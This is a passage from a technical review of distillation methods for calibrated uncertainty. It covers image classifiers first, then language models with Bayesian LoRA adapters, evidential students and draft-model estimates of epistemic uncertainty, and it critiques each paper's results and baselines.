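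Stanton and colleagues found that, among students of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. This is their paper's best evidence that calibration can pass from teacher to student. But students can also get good probabilities in ways other than copying. One student, trained on mixup images at a temperature of 1, had a better negative log-likelihood than its ensemble teacher.

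These results are for ordinary test images, on which the teacher and student are usually both right and so tend to agree. They probably agree less on images of house numbers, where there is no correct class for both to choose.

### Choosing better distillation inputs

If the loss constrains the student only on the distillation inputs, the obvious remedy is to use more varied inputs, though each kind has a drawback.

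Students can be distilled on new images from the same source, which need no labels and which the teacher has not memorised. Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained ensembles on one half and distilled students on either half or both. Students distilled on the new images were better calibrated and closer to their teachers than those distilled on the teachers' own training images. They were also less accurate, because a teacher's predictions are nearly always correct on its own training images but often wrong on new ones. Distilling on both halves combined the advantages, although agreement between students and teachers never rose much above 85%.

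Altered images are easier to get. With an ensemble of five networks, agreement was 84.5% using crops and flips at a temperature of 4, and mixup raised it to only 86%. Heavier alterations are also harder for the student to fit.

Adding images of random noise or house numbers to the distillation set is the most direct way to show a student unfamiliar data. When Stanton and colleagues did this, the students did worse than the baseline on every measure. But all the measures used CIFAR-100 test images, which are familiar data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added images made the students more cautious about noise and house numbers.

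More predictions from the teacher help only if the teacher's uncertainty is good. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, Krishna and Mishra, 2023) starts from an overconfident teacher and takes the opposite approach to Englesson and Azizpour. The teacher sees only the original images, while the student learns from altered copies with the true labels. In six teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, the student was better calibrated than its teacher, and its calibration error was up to five times lower than that of a student trained from scratch. Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, worked better than masking out a square. The method also divides the teacher's loss by the number of classes, which on its own improved calibration but reduced accuracy. So the student's calibration came from the altered images and their labels, while the teacher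 mainly contributed accuracy.

### A network that updates its own targets

A student can also learn without a separate teacher. In *Bayesian Self-Distillation for Image Classification* by Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), a network starts with labels as its targets and gradually replaces them with its own predictions.

Each training image has a Dirichlet distribution over its class probabilities. At first all the evidence, a number $c$, belongs to the labelled class. In each epoch, the prediction $\hat y^t$ counts as one more observation, after the older evidence has been multiplied by a discount $\gamma$. With $A^t$ for the total evidence and $y^t$ for the target, the update is

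$$y^t = \frac{\gamma A^{t-1}\,y^{t-1} + \hat y^t}{\gamma A^{t-1} + 1}, \qquad A^t = \gamma A^{t-1} + 1, \qquad A^0 = c$$

For most of their convolutional networks, Adelöw and colleagues used $c = 1000$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. The first prediction then makes up 0.1% of the target. The total evidence falls towards $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$, so late in training each new prediction makes up 5%. The label's share shrinks accordingly:

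| Epoch | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label's share of the target | 81% | 23% | 2% | 0.2% |

The method applies Bayesian inference to the targets rather than the weights. Adelöw and colleagues treat the predictions as independent measurements of the image by a noisy sensor. This assumption is hard to accept, because the same network makes all the predictions and trains on targets built from its earlier ones. If it confuses two breeds of dog in every epoch, the update counts the mistake as new evidence each time. The discount limits this effect, but in practice the target is a moving average of recent predictions, as they acknowledge for a particular choice of $c$.

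The averaging still works well. With it, a ResNet-152 reached 79.47% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.55% for ordinary training, 79.37% for a student of a three-network ensemble and 80.24% for the ensemble itself. Convolutional networks gained about three points on CIFAR-100 and half a point on CIFAR-10. For a DenseNet-169 on CIFAR-100, the calibration error fell from 19.3% to 7.7% and the negative log-likelihood from 2.59 to 0.75. But the ordinary network was extremely overconfident, and temperature scaling might have corrected much of that.

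Adelöw and colleagues' comparison on a WRN-40-1 includes a tuned temperature. They took the other methods' figures from earlier work, so training details may differ.

| WRN-40-1 on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.04 | 11.16 |
| One tuned temperature | 70.04 | 2.57 |
| Label smoothing | 70.07 | 1.30 |
| Ordinary distillation | 69.60 | 15.18 |
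| Distillation with mixup | 72.48 | 1.21 |
| Distillation with a calibration penalty | 71.07 | 0.98 |
| Self-distillation, $\gamma = 0.97$, $c = 2000$ | 72.34 | 0.85 |
| Self-distillation, $\gamma = 0.95$, $c = 4000$ | 72.79 | 7.08 |

Ordinary distillation made calibration worse than training on labels, while two versions combined with a calibration method reduced the error to about 1%. Adelöw and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a better-calibrated teacher can pass its calibration on. Their own method had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy, but at different settings. Changing $\gamma$ and $c$ moved the error from 0.85% to 7.08% and the accuracy by less than half a point, so the calibration depends largely on tuning, much as it does with a temperature.

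The method also helped on altered and unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 images damaged by blur, noise and similar effects, it made two convolutional networks about 1.5 points more accurate than ordinary training did. Calibration error was lower than with the rival methods at every level of damage, and the gap widened as the damage increased. The best method for telling house numbers from familiar photographs depended on the network and the dataset. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 improved from 88.4 to 90.7 on this task, where 50 is chance.

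The largest gains came when many labels were wrong. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomly reassigned, a ResNet-18 reached 93.4% accuracy instead of 86.8%, and with 80% reassigned, 77.5% instead of 63.6%. The network's predictions, learned partly from similar images with correct labels, gradually replace the wrong labels in the training target. But temporal ensembling, an older method that also averages past predictions, was almost as good at 20% and fell behind only at 80%. These figures are the best accuracies reached during training, and reporting the best favours methods whose accuracy later declines.

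Storing the targets requires little memory. At two bytes per number, they take up 10 megabytes for CIFAR-100 and about 2.6 gigabytes for ImageNet.

### Distilling calibration directly

Huang proposes another method because calibration does not pass from a large model to a small one. The small model outputs a set of probability vectors instead of a single vector, and the set is wide enough to include the large model's prediction for most inputs.

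Conformal prediction determines how wide the set has to be. Someone runs both models on held-out inputs, measures the discrepancy between their predictions for each input and sorts the results. If the set may miss the large model's prediction for a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs, and there are $n$ held-out inputs, the threshold is the discrepancy in position

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

With 999 inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 900th smallest discrepancy between the two models' predictions. The set for a new input contains every probability vector whose discrepancy from the small model's prediction is no larger than this threshold. It includes the large model's prediction at least 90% of the time, however poor the small model is. A further step reduces the set to a single prediction. The large model isn't needed once the threshold is known.

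The guarantee is better than assuming that the student will match the large model, but it has limits that matter for unfamiliar data. It holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it doesn't cover an animal classifier given images of house numbers. It also holds only on average over inputs, so a 90% target can be met with 99% coverage on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones, if at least 82% of the inputs are easy. And the set is meant to contain the large model's prediction, not the truth, so an overconfident large model is still a poor reference.

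A weak small model also needs very wide sets, which satisfy the guarantee but are not very informative. Huang therefore adds a system in which the small model answers only when its decision is likely to agree with the large model's. This system gives the most reliable results of the methods in the thesis, but it still needs the large model for the other inputs.

### A posterior for the student

So far the uncertainty has come from a teacher or from a network's own past predictions. *Bayesian Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the teacher as a prior and calculates a posterior over the student's weights. The teacher can be an ordinary network, and the method needs only its outputs.

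For each training image, the prior favours weights that make the student's output $q$ similar to the teacher's output $p$. It does so through a Dirichlet density with parameters $1 + \lambda p_k$, which is highest at $q = p$. Multiplying these densities over all images and adding the labels gives the log-posterior, up to a constant:

$$\log \pi(\theta \mid D) = \sum_i \sum_k \big(y_{ik} + \lambda p_{ik}\big)\log q_k(x_i; \theta)$$

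This is the ordinary distillation loss with its sign reversed, so a student trained in the usual way has the most probable weights under this posterior. In the formula, the teacher's prediction has the same weight as $\lambda$ extra labels for the image. If the teacher learned from the same labels, however, the posterior includes them twice and will be too narrow.

Fang and colleagues sample from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, the method Korattikara and colleagues used for their teacher. In principle, this addresses the problem with unfamiliar inputs. Many settings of the student's weights fit the teacher about equally well on the training images. Ordinary distillation returns only one of them, while posterior sampling can return many, and their predictions can differ on an unfamiliar image such as a house number.

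The sampled student was barely more accurate than an ordinary student, scoring 84.2% against 84.1% on CIFAR-100 and 96.4% against 96.3% on CIFAR-10. Their uncertainty differed when Fang and colleagues added increasing noise to handwritten digits. An ordinary student's uncertainty rose at first but fell beyond a noise level of 0.3, even though its accuracy was still dropping. Uncertainty began to fall at 0.5 for a variational student and 0.7 for a dropout student, but it kept rising for the posterior samples.

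Their measure of uncertainty, the mean deviance, is

$$-\frac{2}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_k q_k^{(j)} \log q_k^{(j)}$$

for $r$ sampled students. This is twice the expected entropy, so it leaves out the disagreement between the samples, which is what a posterior adds. The sampled students became individually less confident as the noise increased, but the experiment doesn't show how much they disagreed. Nor does it include an ordinary student with a tuned temperature.

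The student also no longer predicts in a single pass, because each prediction now averages over many sampled networks. Sampling the student is less demanding than sampling the teacher, since the student had 3.4 million parameters in the CIFAR experiments and the teacher had 86 million. But storing 25 samples of the student takes about as much memory as the teacher.

*Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several teachers. Its mixture prior adds up the teachers' Dirichlet densities rather than averaging their targets as ordinary distillation would, so the label can shift weight towards one teacher. Suppose one teacher predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the label is the first class, and $\lambda = 4$. Averaging the teachers and adding the label gives a target of (0.6, 0.4). With equal weights,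 the mixture's most probable output is about (0.92, 0.08), because the label supports the first teacher.

In a simulation with known class probabilities, two teachers, each specialised in a different part of the data, had accuracies of 66% and 67%. A student distilled from both in the ordinary way reached 72%. The mixture prior raised this to 79% with equal weights and to 83% when the teacher more confident about an input got more weight. The mean squared error of the student's probabilities against the known ones fell from 0.08 to 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. In a second simulation, with five classes and three teachers, accuracy rose only from 85% to 87%.

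Weighting teachers by their confidence is risky on unfamiliar data, because a teacher outside its speciality may be confidently wrong and would then get more weight than a cautious teacher that is right. The weighting helped the mixture prior in both simulations, but it made no difference to the ordinary student in the first one and reduced the accuracy of a variational student from 77% to 73%.

Fang and colleagues also tested the multi-teacher method on real unfamiliar data. An 8-million-parameter student learned from two larger models to predict where in a cell a protein is found, using only proteins with a single location. It was more uncertain about proteins with several locations than about those with one. They report no score for how well the uncertainty separates the two groups, and no comparison with an ordinary student on this task.

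## Bayesian teachers for language models

Bayesian distillation takes more memory and compute when the language model has 8 billion weights. A variational posterior over all the weights doubles the number of trained parameters to 16 billion. Each draw from it is a full set of weights, which takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the model has to process the text again for every draw. Researchers therefore put the posterior over a small set of added weights, and some then use distillation to avoid the repeated passes.

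### A posterior over a small adapter

The added weights come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$z = W_0 h + BAh$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, so together they have 65,536 entries. A Bayesian adapter keeps $W_0$ fixed and puts a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both.

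*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to get that distribution. BLoB, the variational method, fits an independent Gaussian to each entry of $A$ during fine-tuning and leaves $B$ deterministic. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the Laplace method, which fits a Gaussian around a finished adapter. Its posterior covers about 6 million adapter weights, whereas an earlier method needed a posterior over a billion attention weights. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) also starts from a finished adapter, but sets only one number, the overall noise level. A binary search finds the highest noise level that doesn't worsen predictions on a reference dataset by more than a set tolerance.

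Newer adapters have more flexible posteriors. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) draws small random matrices and expands them into $A$ and $B$. This adds about 420,000 parameters, and training takes about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

A small posterior saves memory, but it doesn't make prediction faster. The adapters sit in every attention layer, so each new draw changes the computation from the first layer onwards and requires another pass through all 8 billion weights.

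### Distilling a variational adapter

In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation via Distillation of Bayesian Large Language Models*, Vejendla, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary adapter to reproduce the average prediction of a Bayesian one. They posted the paper in May 2025 and revised it in February 2026, renaming the method Dist²ill and adding reasoning tasks.

For multiple-choice questions, the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B with a BLoB adapter. It answered each training question with 100 draws of its weights, and the software stored the average. The student was the same model with an ordinary adapter of rank 8. At step $t$ its loss was

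$$\mathcal{L}_t = \alpha_t\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\Vert\,q) + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q), \qquad \alpha_t = \min(t/1000,\ 1)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the distillation weight. The student starts by training on the labels, which teach it to pick the right answer, and moves gradually to the teacher's full distribution. From step 1,000 to step 10,000 it trains only on the teacher's probabilities. Vejendla and colleagues say training on soft targets from the start can be unstable, but they report no results without the schedule.

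The experiments used six sets of questions. In Winogrande, the model must identify which noun a pronoun refers to. ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table includes a BLoB adapter with every weight fixed at its mean, so it predicts in one pass.

| | Negative log-likelihood: ordinary adapter | Mean weights | Teacher | Student | Calibration error (%): mean weights | Teacher | Student |
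|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| ARC, challenge | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| ARC, easy | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

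The student matched its teacher on nearly every measure and needed one pass instead of ten. It also had the best likelihood and calibration of the single-pass methods on all six datasets. Some sampled methods were better calibrated on some datasets. On the small Winogrande set, for example, the Laplace adapter had a calibration error of 4.2%. Accuracy hardly differed, averaging 85.1% for the ordinary adapter, 84.9% for the teacher, 85.6% for the mean weights and 85.5% for the student.

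The column for the mean weights supplies part of the control missing from the image experiments of Morad and colleagues. On average, negative log-likelihood fell from 0.73 for the ordinary adapter to 0.49 for the mean weights and 0.39 for the sampled teacher. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from training the adapter variationally and the rest from averaging over sampled weights, but averaging also halved the calibration error, from 9.1% to 4.6%. Nobody distilled a student from the mean weights, so it is unknown how much of the benefit such a student would have kept.

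Where the student beat the teacher, the comparison was slightly uneven, because the student had learned from averages of 100 draws while the teacher used 10 at test time.

### Paraphrases, losses and the number of samples

On the four smaller datasets, the student also had paraphrased questions. Vejendla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reword each training question without changing its meaning, which doubled the data, and used the teacher's predictions on the new wording as targets. The paraphrases made a large difference to calibration error (in per cent):

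| | Teacher | Student without paraphrases | Student with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 9.9 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Winogrande, medium | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| ARC, challenge | 5.4 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ARC, easy | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Without the paraphrases, the student was worse calibrated than its teacher on all four. Recoloured photographs helped the dropout students of Shen and colleagues similarly, perhaps also because a teacher is less certain about inputs it hasn't memorised. But the paraphrases also gave the student more data. When Vejendla and colleagues trained students on smaller and smaller parts of BoolQ, calibration and likelihood generally got worse. The student matched its teacher on OpenBookQA and BoolQ without any paraphrases, so larger datasets may not need them.

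The comparison of loss functions is less informative than it looks, because the apparent advantage of the usual KL divergence comes from the paraphrases. In the revised paper, the student trained with this loss has a calibration error of 9.2% on the small Winogrande set, compared with 13.2% for the reverse divergence, which swaps teacher and student. The first version gives 13.0% for the usual divergence without paraphrases and the same 13.2% for the reverse. The third option, total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The student trained with it was slightly more accurate than the others on OpenBookQA, but its accuracy dropped to 51% on the small Winogrande set, about what guessing between two answers would give.

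Vejendla and colleagues say they analyze how many weight samples the teacher needs, but their experiments don't include this analysis. The number could matter more here than it did for Morad and colleagues, who drew new samples in every epoch. If the probability of an answer varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.2, a target stored from one draw would be off by about 0.2 in every epoch, while an average of 100 draws would be off by about 0.02.

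### Questions from another subject

To test the models on unfamiliar data, they trained them on OpenBookQA and tested them on ARC and on college-level chemistry and physics. The student was less accurate than the ordinary adapter on all four test sets. The gap was clearest on the easy ARC set, where the student scored 84.8%, the ordinary adapter 86.8% and the teacher 87.1%. So the student lost some of the teacher's ability to generalise, although its accuracy on OpenBookQA was slightly higher.

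In chemistry, the negative log-likelihood was 1.32 for the student, 1.34 for the teacher and 1.91 for the ordinary adapter, and the physics results were similar. Giving each of four answers a probability of 0.25 scores 1.39, so the student was only slightly better than a uniform guess. The ordinary adapter was much worse than one because it gave high probabilities to wrong answers. The student had learned to be less confident, which is useful, but its likelihood is little evidence that it was more confident on the chemistry questions it could answer.

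### Reasoning traces in place of sampled weights

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem can reach different answers on different attempts, because it samples each word from its predicted probabilities. The second half of Dist²ill uses this randomness. The weights stay fixed, so there is no posterior, and the spread of answers shows how much the model's predictions vary across attempts.

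The software samples many solutions to a training problem, puts the final answers into a standard form and counts them. If 60 of 100 solutions give the answer 12, 25 give 18, 8 give 24 and the rest give other numbers, the target probabilities are 0.60 for 12, 0.25 for 18, 0.08 for 24 and 0.07 for "others". The student learns to write three short solutions with different answers in one response. It writes a marker after each solution, and a small added network, the confidence head, uses the model's internal state at the marker to predict the probabilities. The loss combines the usual next-word loss on the text with the cross-entropy between the counted and predicted probabilities. Training adds the cross-entropy term only once the student has begun to learn the format.

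This only works if the counts are themselves well calibrated. Vejendla and colleagues checked several models, and these are the figures for Qwen3-8B:

| Solutions per problem | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 55.5 | 59.3 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| Calibration error (%) | 44.5 | 16.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 8.19 | 5.63 | 3.99 | 3.40 | 2.56 |

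With one solution, the only answer gets a probability of 1, so the calibration error is just the error rate. Using ten solutions removes most of the calibration error. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were less reliable, with calibration errors of 10% to 25% even with 100 solutions, but two with 3 and 4 billion were at least as well calibrated as Qwen3-8B. The likelihoods mean something different from those for multiple-choice questions, because if no solution gives the right answer, that answer has a probability of zero, which the formula replaces with a tiny constant. The figures imply a penalty of about 18.4 for each such problem, so the score mostly measures how often the model failed to find the answer.

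The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Vejendla and colleagues report that the method keeps accuracy and matches the quality of sampled uncertainty with less computation. "One call" is still longer than one ordinary answer because the response contains three solutions. The description of the training data mentions only three sampled solutions per problem. If the targets came from those three alone, every probability would be a multiple of one third, and according to the table above, the counts would be poorly calibrated. Vejendla and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the student cannot learn the right probability if the model never finds a valid solution.

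Counting several solutions avoids a problem that affects most text distillation. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that students trained on one sampled response per prompt systematically underestimate how much the teacher's responses vary. A single stored response acts like a label, whereas drawing a new response in every epoch would give the right average.

Other recent work distils sampled answers into a student that does not generate answers itself. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, train a small model to predict the distribution of an answer's meaning before the language model has produced a word. A wide distribution suggests that the answer may be wrong. On two question-answering datasets, the small model was about as good as repeated sampling at predicting which answers would be wrong.

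A Bayesian teacher can also have a posterior over facts in the world. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a teacher that assigns probabilities to six possible orders of a negotiating partner's priorities. An 8-billion-parameter student learns to write out these probabilities before it speaks, but learns nothing about uncertainty in the teacher's weights. All 1,054 of its responses in the main run contained validly formatted probabilities, though these could still be inaccurate.

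### Softmax and Dirichlet students for text

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, compared a student trained on the teacher's average prediction with one that outputs a Dirichlet distribution. They used two teachers based on Mistral 7B. The first was a Laplace adapter, which they sampled 10,000 times. The second was a Bayesian prompt ensemble, which keeps the model's weights fixed, asks the same question in 10 to 20 wordings, and averages the answers using coefficients learned from a small labelled dataset. Like repeated reasoning, the ensemble has no posterior over the model's weights.

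The softmax student learned the weighted average, while the Dirichlet student learned from the separate predictions, using the same likelihood as Malinin and colleagues. Neither loss used labels, but training stopped when the likelihood of the training labels stopped improving, so the labels still influenced the result.

The tasks were judging whether Amazon and film reviews are positive, detecting spam among YouTube comments, and sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics. Each cell lists the values for the teacher, the softmax student and the Dirichlet student, in that order.

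| Teacher and task | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Amazon | 95.9 / 95.7 / 95.8 | 2.1 / 1.3 / 1.1 | 0.160 / 0.138 / 0.132 |
| Prompts, films | 95.5 / 95.2 / 95.4 | 2.9 / 2.5 / 1.7 | 0.165 / 0.147 / 0.142 |
| Prompts, YouTube | 87.5 / 89.2 / 90.0 | 3.1 / 1.5 / 9.7 | 0.295 / 0.279 / 0.294 |
| Prompts, Yahoo | 59.3 / 60.9 / 61.0 | 19.4 / 12.3 / 4.2 | 2.173 / 1.780 / 1.385 |
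| Laplace, Amazon | 97.3 / 96.5 / 96.6 | 0.9 / 1.3 / 1.0 | 0.092 / 0.107 / 0.105 |
| Laplace, films | 96.1 / 96.4 / 96.1 | 2.0 / 1.0 / 1.9 | 0.125 / 0.118 / 0.125 |
| Laplace, YouTube | 93.2 / 92.9 / 93.2 | 1.5 / 1.9 / 2.1 | 0.170 / 0.182 / 0.176 |
| Laplace, Yahoo | 71.7 / 73.1 / 73.2 | 2.2 / 0.9 / 1.2 | 0.823 / 0.772 / 0.788 |

The two students were about equally accurate. With the prompt ensemble, the Dirichlet student was better calibrated on three of the four tasks. With the Laplace teacher, the softmax student was better calibrated on three of the four, mostly by small margins. Nemani and colleagues write that, with the prompt ensemble, the Dirichlet student had the best likelihood on every task. However, the softmax student had a better likelihood on YouTube comments.

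The Dirichlet student classified the Amazon test set in 252 seconds, while the prompt ensemble took 4,336, a 17-fold speedup. On the other tasks the speedup ranged from 11 to 36 times. The softmax student ran at almost the same speed as the Dirichlet student. Nemani and colleagues give no times for the Laplace teacher because they chose 10,000 samples to be safe and didn't test whether fewer would be enough.

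Students often did better than the prompt ensemble, and Nemani and colleagues say that copying the teacher can't explain this. They suggest two causes, early stopping and a regularising effect of the Dirichlet output. Fine-tuning is another likely cause, since only the students' weights were adapted to the task.

The Dirichlet effect probably arises because the output layer sets $\alpha_c = 1 + \mathrm{softplus}(z_c)$, so every $\alpha_c$ is above 1. With ten classes, the student can give one class a probability of 0.9 only if the $\alpha_c$ add up to more than 90. This limits its confidence, which helps when the teacher is badly overconfident, as the prompt ensemble was on Yahoo questions, but can also hurt. On YouTube comments, the $\alpha_c$ added up to between 2 and 12 for every test comment, which limits the top probability to about 0.92. Underconfidence would then explain most of the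 9.7% calibration error.

The same floor limits how much disagreement the student can represent. With two classes, its mutual information is at most 0.193, the value at $\alpha = (1, 1)$. A teacher split evenly between the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has a mutual information of 0.368, so the student can't match it.

Nemani and colleagues also fixed the sum of the $\alpha_c$ at five times the number of classes for every input, so the student could no longer vary its concentration. With the Laplace teacher, this improved all the scores on film reviews and YouTube comments but worsened calibration on the other two tasks. They ran each fixed version only once, but the result suggests that good probabilities on familiar text don't depend on learning how much the teacher's samples disagree.

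The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of output on at least one task. The student receives one wording of the question, normally the one with the highest weight in the prompt ensemble. On YouTube comments, a softmax student given the lowest-weighted wording reached 93.3% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.196, far better than any student given the highest-weighted one.

### Recognising unfamiliar text

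For this test, the models learned only from Amazon reviews, and Nemani and colleagues measured how well total uncertainty separated those reviews from other text. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 is perfect separation.

| Unfamiliar text | Prompt ensemble | Softmax student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40 | 45 | 82 |
| YouTube comments | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| Yahoo questions | 90 | 83 | 100 |

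The Dirichlet student was best each time, but its perfect score on Yahoo questions is weak evidence that it detects unfamiliar text. Yahoo questions have ten possible classes and Amazon reviews have two, so entropy can reach 2.30 on the questions but can't exceed 0.69 on the reviews. The student's average entropy on Yahoo questions was 2.16. An almost uniform guess over ten classes would score perfectly here, regardless of the text. A model that classifies product reviews may also handle film reviews well, so it isn't obvious that it should treat them as unfamiliar.

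The most convincing case is YouTube comments, where the student did not copy the disagreement within its teacher, the prompt ensemble. The student's mutual information averaged 0.03 on those comments, compared with 0.08 for the ensemble, but its total uncertainty was 0.60, compared with 0.25. Nearly all the student's extra uncertainty was the kind the formula attributes to ambiguity in the data. The softmax student, which has no separate measure of disagreement, also beat the teacher.

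### Using small draft models to estimate disagreement

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) estimates a large model's epistemic uncertainty at each word from the predictions of several small ones. (This is not the Park who developed the latent factor model.) The idea comes from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few words and the large target model checks them all in one pass.

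If $p_\theta$ is the target's prediction with one draw of weights and $p_T$ the average over draws, the epistemic uncertainty is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \Vert p_T)$. Park, Yeom and colleagues replace the draws with $K$ draft models $q_1, \dots, q_K$, whose average is $q_{\text{mix}}$. The estimate then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\Vert\,p_T) = \mathrm{JSD}(q_1, \dots, q_K) + \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}}\,\Vert\,p_T)$$

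The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the drafts' predictions differ. The other term measures how far their average is from the target's. Suppose two drafts predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for two possible words, and the target's average is (0.8, 0.2). The drafts' average is (0.7, 0.3), the JSD is 0.102, the other term is 0.028, and the estimate is their sum, 0.130.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show that the drafts vary as the target would. Suppose every draw of the target's weights gives (0.9, 0.1), so the target has no epistemic uncertainty. If two weak drafts both predict (0.5, 0.5), the estimate is 0.51, all of it due to the drafts' mismatch with the target. Park, Yeom and colleagues explicitly state the substitution as an assumption, and the method depends on it.

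The proxy model and the drafts both learn by distillation. The proxy learns $p_T$ by matching a newly sampled version of the target at each step, much as the students of Rota Bulò and colleagues matched a teacher with newly sampled dropout masks. The drafts learn from solutions that the target generated, and different drafts train on separate parts of the data so that they don't all become alike.

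The target was Llama 3.1 8B, the drafts had 3 billion or 1 billion parameters, and the only dataset was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To get a "true" uncertainty for comparison, Park, Yeom and colleagues added random low-rank noise to the target's weights. They chose the amount of noise by hand instead of fitting it to data, so the resulting uncertainty measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in its weights and need not match its epistemic uncertainty.

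| Drafts with 3 billion parameters | Error (root mean square) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| Best existing distillation method | 0.303 | 0.899 |
| Same data, noisy starting weights | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Separate data, noisy starting weights | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Separate data | 0.204 | 0.917 |

Training the drafts on separate data reduced the error by 38% compared with untrained drafts. Most of this improvement seems to come from training the drafts without extra noise in their starting weights, though Park, Yeom and colleagues credit the variety in the data. A single trained draft, run three times with noise added to its weights, had an error of 0.212, almost as low as that of six separate drafts. Drafts trained on separate data from noisy starting weights did much worse, although their data was just as varied.

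A more practical test used the uncertainty to identify wrong answers to GSM8K problems. The comparison method, TokUR, runs the 8-billion-parameter target three times with noise in its weights. It scored 78.2, where 50 is chance. Trained drafts scored 78.4 and untrained ones 78.5, so distillation did not improve how well the method separated right answers from wrong ones. Distillation did lower the calibration error from 7.6% to 5.8%, but only after a logistic regression, which is a form of recalibration, had converted the uncertainty into a probability.

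The paper's main results list the computation for the 3-billion-parameter drafts as 0.75 times that of TokUR, but this figure counts only the six drafts. The paper also gives a total of 1.08 times, which includes the necessary pass of the large model, so there is no saving. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the computation falls to 0.58 times that of TokUR, but the detection score also falls, to 77.8. Park, Yeom and colleagues argue that speculative decoding runs the drafts anyway, but it can work with one draft, and their method uses six. The detection results also omit the baseline that needs the least computation, the probabilities that the target model gave to its own words.

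### Against a recalibrated model

Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make a language model overconfident, so almost any method that softens its predictions will look good compared with an ordinary adapter. An adapter with its temperature tuned on held-out questions would be a better baseline, but none of the three papers on distillation includes one.

Vejendla and colleagues clearly improve on an uncalibrated fine-tuned model, nearly halving the negative log-likelihood on average without losing accuracy on familiar questions. Nemani and colleagues compare their students only with the sampled teachers and treat recalibration as out of scope. Their results show that one student pass can replace many teacher passes, but not that the students outperform any kind of ordinary fine-tuned model. In the work of Park, Yeom and colleagues, the closest equivalent to an ordinary model is the untrained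 drafts, which detect errors just as well.

Samplawski and colleagues did test a tuned temperature, though against Bayesian adapters rather than distilled students. On OpenBookQA, with Qwen3 models of several sizes, temperature scaling was often competitive with BLoB and the training-free method. They argue that fine-tuning improves accuracy little on most of the usual datasets. On the harder ARC questions, for example, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Bayesian adaptation is then a very compute-intensive way to calibrate a model that could already answer the questions. They say the same of the easy ARC set, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, which together with the harder ARC set are four of the six datasets that Vejendla and colleagues used. On the other two, both from Winogrande, Samplawski and colleagues found that the methods' results converged as the training set grew.

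These results come from other models, so they don't prove that tuning a temperature would have matched the distilled student, but they make it likely that much of the student's advantage on familiar questions would disappear in such a comparison. The strongest simple baseline would be the variational adapter's mean weights with a tuned temperature. Even without the tuned temperature, the mean weights were slightly more accurate than the student and achieved most of the improvement in likelihood, and they also need only one pass.

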